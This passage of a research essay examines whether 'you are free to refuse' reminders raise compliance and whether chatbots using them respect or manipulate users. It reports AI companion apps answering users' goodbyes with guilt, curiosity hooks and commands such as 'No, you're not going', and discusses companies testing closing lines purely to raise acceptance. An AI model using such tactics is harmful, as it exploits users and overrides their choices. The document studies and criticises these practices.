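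Evidence from real police searches supports the same conclusion, though less reliably, because nobody randomised the warnings. The criminologist Illya Lichtenberg found that drivers in Ohio were no less likely to consent to searches after the state made police tell them they were free to leave. Many drivers he interviewed had not believed the police and thought they would be searched anyway. In New Jersey, police had to show that people knew they could refuse, and began using written consent forms. About 95% of drivers were still consenting nearly thirty years later, when the state's supreme court banned requests to search stopped cars without reasonable suspicion.

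Sommers and Bohns also warn that an ineffective reminder can do harm, because courts tend to treat a reminder as proof that consent was voluntary. A driver who was told he could refuse but felt unable to will find it harder to argue that he was under pressure.

### Words for refusing

People who know they can refuse but still don't may need help with how to do it. Rachel Schlund of Cornell University tested this idea with Sommers and Bohns in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer* (2024). They used the same phone request, but this time told everyone that they could refuse and gave only some people words for doing so.

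In the first study, 86 people heard "If you'd like to refuse, you may do so." Another 88 heard "If you'd like to refuse, please say the words, 'I'd rather not.'" Both groups also heard that refusing would not affect their payment or participation. The experimenter, one of two student assistants who did not know the hypothesis, then held out a small basket and waited. The researchers asked for consent to use the data only after people had responded to the request, because a consent form at the start could have affected their answers.

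Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 how easy, comfortable and free it was, or would have been, to say no. Those given words to refuse with averaged 4.71, against 4.25 for those told only that they could refuse (d = 0.33, p = 0.029). Fewer of them handed over their phones, 70% against 80%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers then wrote longer scripts to sharpen the contrast, and offered a choice of "I'd rather not" or "No, thank you". They piloted these on 38 people before running the main experiment on 323 people at two universities.

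| Experiment | Felt freedom, told they may refuse | Felt freedom, given words | Complied, told they may refuse | Complied, given words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (174 people) | 4.25 | 4.71 | 80% | 70% |
| Pilot (38 people) | 3.88 | 4.89 | 95% | 58% |
| Study 2 (323 people) | 4.51 | 4.83 | 83% | 78% |

In the pilot, eight of the 19 people told they could refuse did so, compared with one of the 19 who were not told. This result was fragile, because one more refusal in the second group would have cut the odds ratio for refusing from about 13 to about 6. In Study 2, which used the same scripts and procedure, the gap in compliance shrank from 37 percentage points to 5 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.197). Schlund and her colleagues found no demographic differences that might explain the change. The simplest explanation is that the pilot's result was partly due to chance.

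They had used the pilot to help decide how many people Study 2 needed, which left Study 2 too small to reliably detect an effect on compliance of the size it found. For a more precise estimate, they pooled Studies 1 and 2 and left out the pilot because small samples can exaggerate effects. That was the cautious choice, since the pooled effect on compliance is statistically significant when the pilot is included.

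Excluding the pilot, the effect on felt freedom was d = 0.27 (interval 0.10 to 0.45). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one told they could refuse would report feeling freer about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect is small but fairly secure, because it appeared in both preregistered studies.

The odds of refusing were 1.54 times as high among people who were also given words for saying no (interval 0.99 to 2.37, p = 0.053). If 18 in 100 people refuse when told only that they may, about 25 would refuse when given the words, though the data are compatible with anything from 18 to 34. Schlund and colleagues consider the effect on compliance unproven and probably small. They add that a charity might like a script that makes donors feel freer without losing it many donations.

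Both studies measured felt freedom only after people had decided, so the extra refusals could have raised the average rating if people who had just said no remembered refusing as easy. This is unlikely to explain much of the gaps, which were 0.46 and 0.32. Even if refusers rated their freedom a full point higher than everyone else, ten extra refusals in a hundred would raise the average by only 0.1.

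The paper's contrast with the 2019 advice is a more serious problem. Schlund and colleagues write that telling people they may refuse does little for felt freedom, while giving them words to refuse with helps. But the estimate for the advice in 2019 was 0.24, nearly the same as the 0.27 for the words. The effect of the words was statistically significant largely because 497 people took part, compared with 105 in 2019. The safest reading is that the words make people feel somewhat freer than the advice alone, and that the advice alone may also help a little.

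### Politeness or a threatened freedom

Sommers and Bohns argue that people comply for reasons that are "social, not informational". People can learn from a warning what will happen to their money or legal position if they refuse, but the warning doesn't make refusing less awkward. Refusing may imply that the request is improper or that the person making it can't be trusted, so people agree to things they would rather not do to spare both sides the embarrassment. Giving people words for refusing, such as "I'd rather not", should help because the words come from the experimenter, who might otherwise take offence, so using them is unlikely to seem rude.

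Reactance theory puts the obstacle in a threat to freedom, which makes people less willing to agree. One rule can cover both accounts. Let W be how much a person wants to grant the request (negative if she would rather not), R the willingness she loses through reactance, as before, and C the social cost of refusing. She agrees if

W − R + C > 0

A reminder that reduces reactance makes agreement more likely, while anything that reduces the embarrassment of refusing makes it less likely. So giving people words for refusing can only raise compliance or leave it unchanged if it works solely through reactance, whereas compliance should fall or stay the same if it works solely by removing embarrassment.

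In the phone experiments, compliance fell with both the advice in 2019 and the words in 2024, but neither drop was statistically significant. People also felt rather unfree and overwhelmingly said yes, although reactance should make people who feel pressured more likely to refuse. Both results favour the social account.

A supporter of reactance theory could reply that the advice told participants about a freedom, which the experimenter's request then threatened. Brehm held that people feel reactance only about freedoms they believe they have, and most participants who didn't get the advice were unsure whether they could refuse without penalty. The supporter could also reply that both groups in 2024 heard that they could refuse, so any reactance may have been low in both, and the words had little to reduce. Nobody measured anger or negative thoughts, the usual signs of reactance, so the experiments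 can't rule out either reply.

The social account also has a gap, because it does not explain the BYAF effect. If a reminder made refusing less embarrassing, fewer people should give bus money, but Guéguen and Pascual found that more did. The two sets of results are compatible if R matters more in the street, where it is easy to walk on, and C matters more in a laboratory, where the experimenter is holding out a basket. That is plausible, but a rule with two adjustable quantities can fit almost any result unless they are measured separately. The felt-freedom score does not separate them, since a person could find refusing difficult because she feels pressured or because she feels rude.

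It is also unclear which social pressure the words relieve. Sommers and Bohns consider deference to authority and mindless habit as well as embarrassment. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier as readily when given an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") as when given a real one. People who handed over their phones to someone who wanted "to check for some things" may also have been following a routine. In that case a phrase for refusing, polite or not, might work by interrupting the routine. It might also suggest that other people refuse, or that the experimenter expects some to.

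The best evidence that embarrassment makes it hard to refuse comes from comparing requests made in person with those made at a distance. In earlier experiments that Sommers and Bohns describe, participants approached more than 14,000 strangers with requests such as borrowing a phone or vandalising a library book. People found it harder to refuse face to face than the askers had expected, and complied less when the request came by e-mail or flyer. Stanley Milgram found that fewer people obeyed orders to give electric shocks when the orders came by telephone, though distance may weaken authority as well as embarrassment.

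### Students, strangers and a missing comparison

Embarrassment alone does not explain why nearly everyone in the laboratory agreed to have their unlocked phone searched in another room. In *Free to Say No*, by Irrational Labs's figures, only 45% of people agreed to a plain request to lend a stranger their phone, although that request was also made face to face and was much less intrusive. The laboratory probably added other reasons to comply, such as the researcher's authority, trust in the university, or the feeling that a participant should cooperate. If so, giving people words for refusing may matter less where they already find it easy to say no.

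The participants in the phone experiments were also a narrow group. Nearly all were students in the US, most were women, and their average age was between about 19 and 23. The 2024 work on searches used a more representative sample and found that the gap between imagined and actual compliance extends beyond students, but it did not test words for refusing. None of the studies varied the asker's power or status. Schlund and colleagues think a polite phrase may not be enough for someone with less power than the person asking, such as an employee whose manager wants a favour.

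Everyone in the 2024 experiments heard that they could refuse, so the experiments compare one freedom reminder with another and cannot estimate the effect of the BYAF technique. A third group with no reminder would have shown whether "you may refuse" made people feel freer than a plain request did, and whether it raised or lowered compliance. The 2019 study had a group without a reminder but no group with one, and because its questions and participants were different, combining its averages with those from 2024 would be unsafe.

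## Freedom language from robots and chatbots, 2011 to 2026

If people hand over their phones partly to spare the person asking some embarrassment, they should find it easier to refuse a machine. Reactance theory's prediction is less definite, because a command on a screen can threaten a freedom just as a neighbour's can, but people may not bother to resist something they can switch off. Researchers began studying this with robots, about a decade before most people could talk to a fluent chatbot.

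### Advice from robots

Roubroeks, Ham and Midden reported in *The Dominant Robot* (2010) that threatening robots cause reactance, especially when the robot's goals conflict with the person's. Their *When Artificial Social Agents Try to Persuade People* (2011) tested whether reactance depends on how much of the machine people can see. Participants got advice as text alone, with a still picture of a robotic agent, or with a short film clip of it. Those who saw the picture or the film felt more reactance than those who got only text. The study also confirmed the earlier finding that controlling language arouses reactance.

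If this result holds for chatbots, it limits what a freedom reminder can do. Most chatbots communicate in text, the form that aroused the least reactance, so a reminder that works by removing reactance would have less to remove.

In 2018, Ghazali and colleagues varied how human a robot seemed. *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* compared a robot that only spoke and blinked with one that also moved its head and changed its facial expression. In *Poker Face Influence*, people played a decision-making game and got persuasive advice in writing or from a robot. The robot with minimal social cues aroused less reactance, broadly in line with the 2011 result.

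*Polite But Boring* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) describes another experiment by Ghazali and colleagues that had the opposite result. People received dietary advice in commanding language, and the commands aroused more reactance as text than when they came from a robot with non-verbal cues. A face may make a command feel more like an order from a person, but a friendly look may also soften it. These experiments do not show when one effect outweighs the other.

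People also seem to accept less pushiness from machines than from other people. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, published in 2021, compared ways for a robot to get people to comply when its task conflicts with what they want. Nearly all of them got more compliance than waiting did, except commands and threats, which led to reactance, and about a third of participants did not comply. Participants found polite requests as acceptable as waiting, but accepted the harsher methods only from a human member of the household.

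The nearest robot equivalent of a stranger asking for bus fare is an experiment by Srinivasan and a colleague, which Cox and colleagues also describe. People were more likely to help a social robot when it asked politely than when it asked directly. But Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports research suggesting that people are more likely to obey AI systems that sound robotic, even though they like personable ones better. A freedom reminder could likewise make a chatbot more pleasant without making people more likely to follow its recommendations.

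### The closest test with a chatbot

No known published experiment has tested freedom reminders from AI systems, though one would be simple to design. A chatbot would make the same recommendation to everyone, and a random half of its messages would end with a line such as "the decision is entirely yours". The closest published study is *Polite But Boring*, in which Cox and colleagues compared three styles of chatbot advice in a sample of 158 people in the US.

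Participants imagined being someone who had decided to change a habit but was about to go back on that decision. In one scenario, a person with high blood pressure had decided to eat better but now wanted a large fast-food meal. Participants told a chatbot what they intended to do, and the language model GPT-4o wrote a reply of one or two sentences arguing against it. Each participant did this twice, once for a personal choice such as diet, sleep or money, and once for a choice that affects society, such as flying, watering plants with a hosepipe or not voting.

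Cox and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbot styles. The direct chatbot wrote messages such as "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese." The polite one wrote messages such as "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal". The third seemed to let its disapproval slip out and then corrected itself, often saying "um" and "uh". Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7 and described in their own words how it affected their plan. A researcher who did not know which style each person had seen classified these answers as showing no effect, second thoughts or a change of plan.

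| | Direct | Polite | Slips and hesitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Felt threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers reporting no effect | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Answers reporting a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The polite chatbot did better than the direct one on every measure, by 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations on the ratings. Its odds of changing someone's plan were about four times as high (g of about 0.77).

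The evidence is a little weaker than it appears from the published significance tests, because Cox and colleagues treated the 316 answers as independent although each person gave two. In the worst case, where each person's two answers were identical, the p-value for the difference in intentions would be about 0.04 instead of 0.0004, which is still statistically significant.

The cause of the difference is much less clear. Some polite replies acknowledged the user's freedom ("I respect your choice"), but others only suggested that the user "might consider" an alternative. The polite chatbot could also give reasons, such as a meal being healthier, while the direct chatbot's prompt did not require it to give any. The hedging, the reasons or the expressions of respect could each have made the polite replies more persuasive.

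Reactance alone probably does not explain a difference this large. The pooled correlations for human messages suggest that removing the anger caused by forceful wording would raise persuasion by a g of about 0.10, while the polite chatbot's advantage was nearly eight times that. Giving reasons is an obvious possible explanation for the rest. The imaginary setting is another, since it is easy to give up a pizza you were never going to eat.

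Cox and colleagues published all 316 replies, so another researcher could compare the polite messages that acknowledged the user's choice with those that did not. The comparison would be rough, because there were only 110 polite replies and GPT-4o, rather than random assignment, determined which ones included the acknowledgement.

The experiment also had no group that got no advice, so nobody can tell whether the direct chatbot discouraged people from changing their plans or only encouraged them less than the polite one. Some people resisted the direct chatbot, including one who wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm". But Krpan and Dolan found that a command can make people angry and still strengthen their intentions compared with plain information.

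The two studies also appear to disagree on social issues. During the pandemic, commands seemed less threatening, relative to plain advice, to people who believed their choices affected society. In *Polite But Boring*, direct messages made people slightly angrier on social topics than on personal ones, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). One participant objected that the chatbot "had no place in pushing me to vote or not". People may accept orders about the public good more readily from a government than from a chatbot.

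### Saying goodbye to an AI companion

Companies market AI companions, such as Replika and Character.ai, as friends or romantic partners rather than assistants. Most of these companies earn more when people chat longer, so they have a reason to discourage users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user says goodbye.

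The researchers first audited six popular apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's messages in 200 short conversations with each app, and the researchers ended each one with a farewell chosen at random from a prepared list. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there. In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies did, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is for mental wellbeing, produced none. The abstract describes the sample as 1,200 "real farewells" and gives a rate of 37%, but no real users were saying goodbye, and the rate falls to 31% when Flourish is included.

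Next, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

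| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

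All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. The one that hinted at a secret worked best, and De Freitas and colleagues attribute its effect to curiosity. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

People who were told "No, you're not going" stayed about four times as long as people who got the neutral goodbye, although reactance theory might lead us to expect such controlling language to make them leave at once. Participants also rated how angry the reply had made them. For all five manipulative replies, anger statistically explained part of the increase in messages and words but none of the increase in time. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people were reasserting their freedom by arguing with the chatbot.

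The conversations support that reading. Among the people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and some who read "No, you're not going" answered with lines such as "Are you threatening me?" These people were writing more but not complying with the chatbot's demand to stay, so a company that counted only messages would record their protests as engagement.

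The questionnaire had three items about anger and none about a threat to freedom, so this is weak evidence about reactance in Brehm's sense. People also rated their anger after the extra conversation, which could have changed their memory of how they felt when it began.

The comparison with a neutral goodbye probably also overstates the effect of emotional pressure. The goodbye closed the conversation, while the other replies contained a question, a demand or a promise of something more. A harmless question, such as what the user was planning for the evening, would probably have kept some people there too. Adding a sixth group with such a reply would show how much of the effect comes from emotional pressure and how much from leaving the conversation open.

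None of the replies told people they were free to go. A line such as "Stay or leave, it's up to you" would have made this a direct test of the BYAF technique, with staying in the conversation, instead of giving bus fare, as the favour. If Guéguen and Pascual's result held here, people would stay longer, but if the line only made it less awkward to leave, they would go sooner.

### How strongly AI systems persuade

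A closing sentence is a small part of how a chatbot can change someone's mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured the overall persuasive effect of conversations with AI in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had.

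Compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics, chatting with the AI systems moved people's views by about 13 points, while champion debaters moved them by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary members of the public by 4.7. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had chatted with the AI system gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had chatted with professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

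The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters had. The AI systems then did no better than debaters who had practised against them (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

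If persuasion comes mostly from claims, a freedom reminder such as "the choice is yours" should add little, because it makes no claim about the issue. The 89% is a correlation between group averages, though, so tone could still have a modest effect within each group.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe no condition that varied freedom language. Their closest analysis measured how forcefully people and AI systems wrote by counting words that express certainty, such as "definitely", and hedges, such as "perhaps". The AI systems used fewer of both than the human persuaders, and adjusting for this did not reduce the AI systems' advantage. But a persuader can be certain about the facts and still leave the choice to the listener, so the analysis is of little help in judging the effect of freedom reminders.

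The donation experiment is closer to the street experiments because it measured compliance. Participants, whether or not they gave, rated their partner on seven ways of getting people to donate, including appeals to regret and attempts to build commitment. They did not rate how free they felt to refuse, so it is unclear whether the AI system raised more money by making people want to give or by making it hard to refuse.

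An experiment on this scale could have settled the question. Detecting the small effect in the low-risk BYAF studies would take about 5,400 people, and Hackenburg and colleagues had more than that. Text chats also don't require helpers trained to keep a neutral expression.

### From the street to a chat window

Published research does not show what a freedom reminder does when an AI system uses it, so any estimate has to be inferred from the older experiments. Most of that evidence suggests a smaller effect in text chat than in person. Fillon and colleagues found that the reminder worked better face to face, and people generally comply less with requests made by e-mail or flyer than with those made in person.

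Most explanations of why the phrase works also predict a weaker effect when it comes from a machine. Few people feel they owe a chatbot something for permission to refuse, or feel guilty about turning it down. If the phrase works by reducing reactance, there may be less to reduce when the request comes as plain text. Commitment is the main exception, because people can feel that a decision was their own whether a person or a machine reminded them that they were free to refuse.

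In the earlier rule, W − R + C > 0, C is the social cost of refusing. A user can close a chat window without seeing anyone's disappointment, so C should be lower for a chatbot than for an experimenter holding out a basket. A lower C means fewer reluctant agreements and leaves less for a reminder of the freedom to refuse to change, whether the reminder makes refusing easier or harder.

C is probably not zero, though. Of the people who wrote back to Jessie after a manipulative reply, 43% were polite, as were a similar share of those who had just read a message that they were not going anywhere. One of them offered to come back after eight in the evening. People who chose to reply are probably politer than average, but many people apply the manners of human conversation to software, and some who chat with an AI system don't know that it is one.

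The effect of freedom language also depends on what the chatbot asks for. A stranger who asks for bus fare wants something for himself, while a chatbot that recommends a savings plan appears to be helping the user. Someone who has asked for advice already knows she can ignore it, so reminding her of this adds less than it would for a pedestrian approached by surprise. An AI fundraiser or sales agent is more like the stranger asking for bus fare, so the street experiments are a better guide to how people would respond to it.

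But even a tiny effect can matter at the scale on which AI systems operate. Suppose that a chatbot makes an offer to a million people, 5% accept it without a reminder, and the true effect is the g of 0.11 from the seven low-risk BYAF studies:

Odds ratio = e^(0.11 × 1.814) = 1.22

Odds with the reminder = (0.05 / 0.95) × 1.22 = 0.064

Acceptance with the reminder = 0.064 / 1.064 = 6.0%

That is about 10,000 more acceptances from one added sentence. The interval around the 0.11 is wide, and its ends correspond to about 13,000 fewer acceptances and about 48,000 more.

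A company could find out which is true much faster than researchers in the street. It would need about 7,600 people for each version of the message to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%. A service that made a million such offers a day would have enough data in about 22 minutes, and could compare twenty wordings with the plain offer in under four hours. About one in twenty wordings that had no effect would look better or worse than the plain offer by chance, so the company would need to retest the apparent winner, which would take another 22 minutes.

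Such tests would show which wording gets the most acceptances, but not why. De Freitas and colleagues' results suggest that complaints would not reveal the reason either. The reply that hinted at a secret kept people chatting longest. People recognised it as manipulative, but it did not make them more likely to say they would quit the app.

An AI system could also tailor the reminder to the person. Evidence on personalised persuasion is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, which found that messages generative AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found only small effects of personalisation. Tailoring might help more than usual with freedom reminders if only some people need them. In the 2024 vaccination experiment,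 the mandatory message aroused more reactance only among people prone to it. A system that could identify these people might use the reminder only with them, though nobody seems to have tried this.

Repeating the phrase could help or hurt. People in the street experiments usually heard it once, from a stranger they would never meet again, while a daily chatbot user might read it hundreds of times. By then it may have little or no effect. After two short conversations, some people found Cox and colleagues' polite chatbot bland, and one wrote, "I felt it was just already printed up". Even strong persuasion in a chat fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect.

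## Whether an AI's freedom reminder respects choice or exploits it

A company can learn within hours whether "the decision is entirely yours" makes users more likely to accept its chatbot's offers. But people who agree on the size of the effect can still disagree about whether the sentence treats users well, since some may see it as ordinary good manners and others as a sales trick that works because it looks polite.

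### The case for respect

A reminder that the user is free to refuse is usually true, because the user can ignore a chatbot's advice and close the window. A chatbot that gives this reminder is more honest than a salesman who invents a deadline.

The reminder can also inform people. In the phone-search experiments, it settled most people's doubts about whether they could refuse without penalty. Users of AI systems may have similar doubts. A patient may not know whether she can turn down a chatbot's suggestion and still see a doctor, and an employee may wonder whether his manager will hear that he ignored the company's assistant.

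The argument from reactance goes further, holding that a freedom reminder raises compliance by helping people decide better. Suppose a health chatbot tells a man to have a mole checked, and he refuses because he dislikes taking orders. He has decided out of irritation, which has nothing to do with the mole. If a reminder removes the irritation, he can think about the mole. On this view, the reminder removes a bad influence on his decision without adding another.

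The best reply is that irritation at being pushed is often justified, because it warns people that somebody wants a yes from them and may not have their interests at heart. A reminder that calms people without making the request any less pushy removes a useful warning. This doesn't harm the man with the mole, because the chatbot has no stake in his answer, but it might harm someone talking to a chatbot that sells insurance. She can't tell from the reminder which kind of chatbot she is talking to, because a dishonest adviser can say it as easily as an honest one.

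The argument that a freedom reminder informs people is weak when they asked for the advice, since they already know they can ignore it. If the reminder still makes them more likely to follow the advice, it must do so by some means other than telling them something new.

### The case for exploitation

Critics object that a company may include the reminder because it gets more people to agree, as when it tests twenty closing lines and keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate. The reminder makes users feel free but gives them no new options. Critics fear what psychologists call "compliance without pressure", in which people do what somebody else wants and believe it was their own idea.

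Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) quotes Joseph Raz, who held that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A freedom reminder leaves the options alone, so the disagreement is about whether it does anything bad to the way people decide.

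Defenders can reply that a selfish motive doesn't make a practice bad. A shop that prints its prices clearly because this increases sales is still treating its customers well. They can add that it is a weak objection to say the reminder doesn't change the options, since accurate information, such as a nutrition label, doesn't change what it describes.

They can add an argument from the debate about nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them. A doctor describing an operation has to put either its survival rate or its death rate first, and a chatbot's message has to end somehow, so they can argue that choosing the ending on purpose isn't manipulative. Noggle replies that passengers in a crowded subway carriage can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.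 Similarly, some influence from the closing line is unavoidable, but this doesn't excuse a writer who picks the line for how many people it sways.

The best argument on each side depends on whether people who agree after a reminder have decided better or worse than they would have without it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a decision worse, and some think this is the wrong question.

### Four accounts of manipulation

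Some accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The textbook example is a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink. Taken strictly, this definition excludes a plain sentence on a screen, but it also excludes nagging and guilt trips, which most people would call manipulative. A looser definition that counts every non-rational influence would include dressing smartly for a job interview.

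Jason Hanna's version avoids both problems. He suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that make someone's deliberation worse. Whether a freedom reminder is manipulative then depends on how it works. A reminder that removes irritation probably improves deliberation, while one that makes refusing feel mean probably harms it.

Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as a form of trickery. Beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. For example, a belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make somebody's mental states fall short of these ideals. The belief that you may refuse is true, but the reminder can still mislead by implication, because an adviser who stresses your freedom seems to have nothing to gain. And if the guilt explanation of the "but you are free" technique is right, the reminder makes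 people feel worse about refusing a stranger than the situation warrants.

Theorists who define manipulation as trickery disagree about whose standards determine whether a state of mind is faulty. Noggle (1996) holds that a manipulator tries to induce a state of mind that he himself regards as faulty. Others hold that the state must actually be faulty, whatever the manipulator thinks. A company that has never considered why its closing line works could therefore trick people on the second view but not on Noggle's.

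*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Users can see the reminder but not how it influences them. Few know that psychologists have studied the sentence as a way of raising compliance, and none can see when a company has chosen it over other wordings. It is less clear that the reminder exploits a weakness. Disliking being ordered about is hardly a weakness, but a habit of trusting anyone who sounds relaxed may be one.

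Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that manipulation can be open. His *(Online) Manipulation* gives the example of a father who tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York. She sees what he is doing, but feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also points out that, on the hidden-influence view, manipulation stops being manipulation once the target notices it. A customer who has read about Guéguen and Pascual's experiment could then not be manipulated by a freedom reminder, while her neighbour, who gets the same message from the same company, could. Klenk thinks the hidden-influence view puts the responsibility in the wrong place, because it makes the wrong depend on what the victim happens to notice and encourages governments to educate the public instead of regulating companies.

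On Klenk's alternative account, a speaker manipulates someone if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method and doesn't care whether that method shows her any reasons she has for it. Klenk calls this lack of concern indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation*. He had earlier called it carelessness, but that made people think of lazy manipulators, when many are careful schemers.

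Whether adding "You are free to refuse" counts as manipulation depends largely on whether we judge that sentence alone or the whole message. The sentence gives no reason to accept anything, so if we judge it alone, any company that adds it to raise acceptance manipulates. If we judge the whole message, a company that carefully explains why a savings plan suits the customer may pass, even though it also welcomes the extra acceptances the sentence brings. Judging the whole message seems fairer, because people read the whole message. But a company could then use a few good arguments to excuse a lot of manipulation, so it makes sense to ask what the sentence adds as well.

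Here is how the accounts apply to three ways in which a chatbot might come to use the reminder.

| Account | An adviser adds it as a courtesy, and it eases irritation | A company keeps it because acceptance rises, and it eases irritation | A company keeps it because acceptance rises, and it makes refusing feel mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or worsening reason | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
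| Trickery | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, unless it suggests that the company has no stake | Manipulation, if the guilt is unwarranted and, for Noggle in 1996, the company thinks so |
| Hidden influence | Not manipulation | Arguable, because users don't know why the line is there | Manipulation, unless users notice what is happening |
| Indifference | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if the company doesn't care whether users see good reasons | Manipulation, on the same condition |

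The accounts mostly agree about the courteous adviser and about the company that profits from guilt. They disagree about the company in the middle column, which does people no obvious harm but doesn't care whether it harms them. That is probably the most common case in business.

It is also hard to say whether a chatbot manipulates people, because it may have no intentions. Noggle imagines an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps whichever gets more people to buy or to stay. It could settle on influences that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. He lists several responses. We could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and conclude that the algorithm doesn't manipulate. We could also say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care. The last response is the most useful for freedom reminders, because designers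 can change the system.

### The same acceptance rate, a week later

Acceptance rates alone are little evidence of whether a freedom reminder respects choice or exploits it, as an example with invented figures shows. A chatbot recommends something to 100 users without a reminder. Of these, 30 accept, and 24 of the 30 still endorse their decision a week later. Another 100 users get the same recommendation with a reminder, and 45 accept. A week later, 39 of the 45 might still endorse their decision (case A), or only 25 might (case B).

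| Out of 100 users (invented figures) | No reminder | Reminder, case A | Reminder, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Accept and still endorse it a week later | 24 | 39 | 25 |
| Accept and no longer endorse it | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Share of accepters who still endorse it | 80% | 87% | 56% |

The odds ratio for acceptance is 1.9 in both cases, about the same as in several of the street experiments. A company that looked only at acceptance would see the same result in each. In case A, the reminder leads 15 more people to a decision they are content with and no more people to one they regret, while in case B it leads to one more contented person and 14 more who wish they had said no.

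The numbers per 100 users are better evidence than the percentages in the last row, for the same reason that total gifts were a safer comparison than average gifts in the bus-fare experiment.

Case A fits the reactance explanation, in which irritation had kept people from something they wanted. Case B fits the guilt explanation, or the possibility that the reminder made users trust a recommendation they shouldn't have. Anyone who thinks manipulation makes people decide badly will object to case B and approve of case A.

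Under Klenk's account, both cases get the same verdict, because the verdict depends on what the speaker cared about when choosing the method. If the company measured only acceptance, it would have kept the sentence in either case, and its users in case A were lucky. This seems right as a judgement of the company, but as a judgement of the sentence it leaves out what users would care about most.

A good result also doesn't settle whether the method was acceptable. Noggle describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Most people would think the friend was right on balance, but would still have preferred him to use honest means. The same argument could be made for a freedom reminder in an app that helps smokers quit, but giving reasons would still be better if they were enough.

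Endorsement after a week is also an imperfect measure. According to commitment theory, people hold more firmly to acts they feel they chose freely, so a reminder could raise endorsement without improving anybody's decision. A company could check for this by telling half of the accepters that it had added the line because it raises acceptance, then asking whether they were still content. If endorsement fell sharply, the original answers would have depended heavily on people not knowing why the line was there. The company should also question the people who refused, since some may wish they had accepted.

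None of this would be expensive. With 100 users in each group, the difference between 6 and 20 regretful accepters has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 23 percentage points, so even a study this small would distinguish case B from the plain request. Real reminders probably have smaller effects than in this invented example, but a popular chatbot has enough users for a study to detect them.

### Four tests and three replies

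Users and regulators often have only the messages and some knowledge of the company to judge by. Each account of manipulation suggests something they can check.

On the trickery account, one question is whether the user can refuse without losing anything. If not, "you are free to refuse" is false or at least misleading. If manipulation can also be a kind of pressure, as nagging is, another question is whether the AI system drops the matter after a no. If it keeps asking, the reminder was not a real offer to accept refusal.

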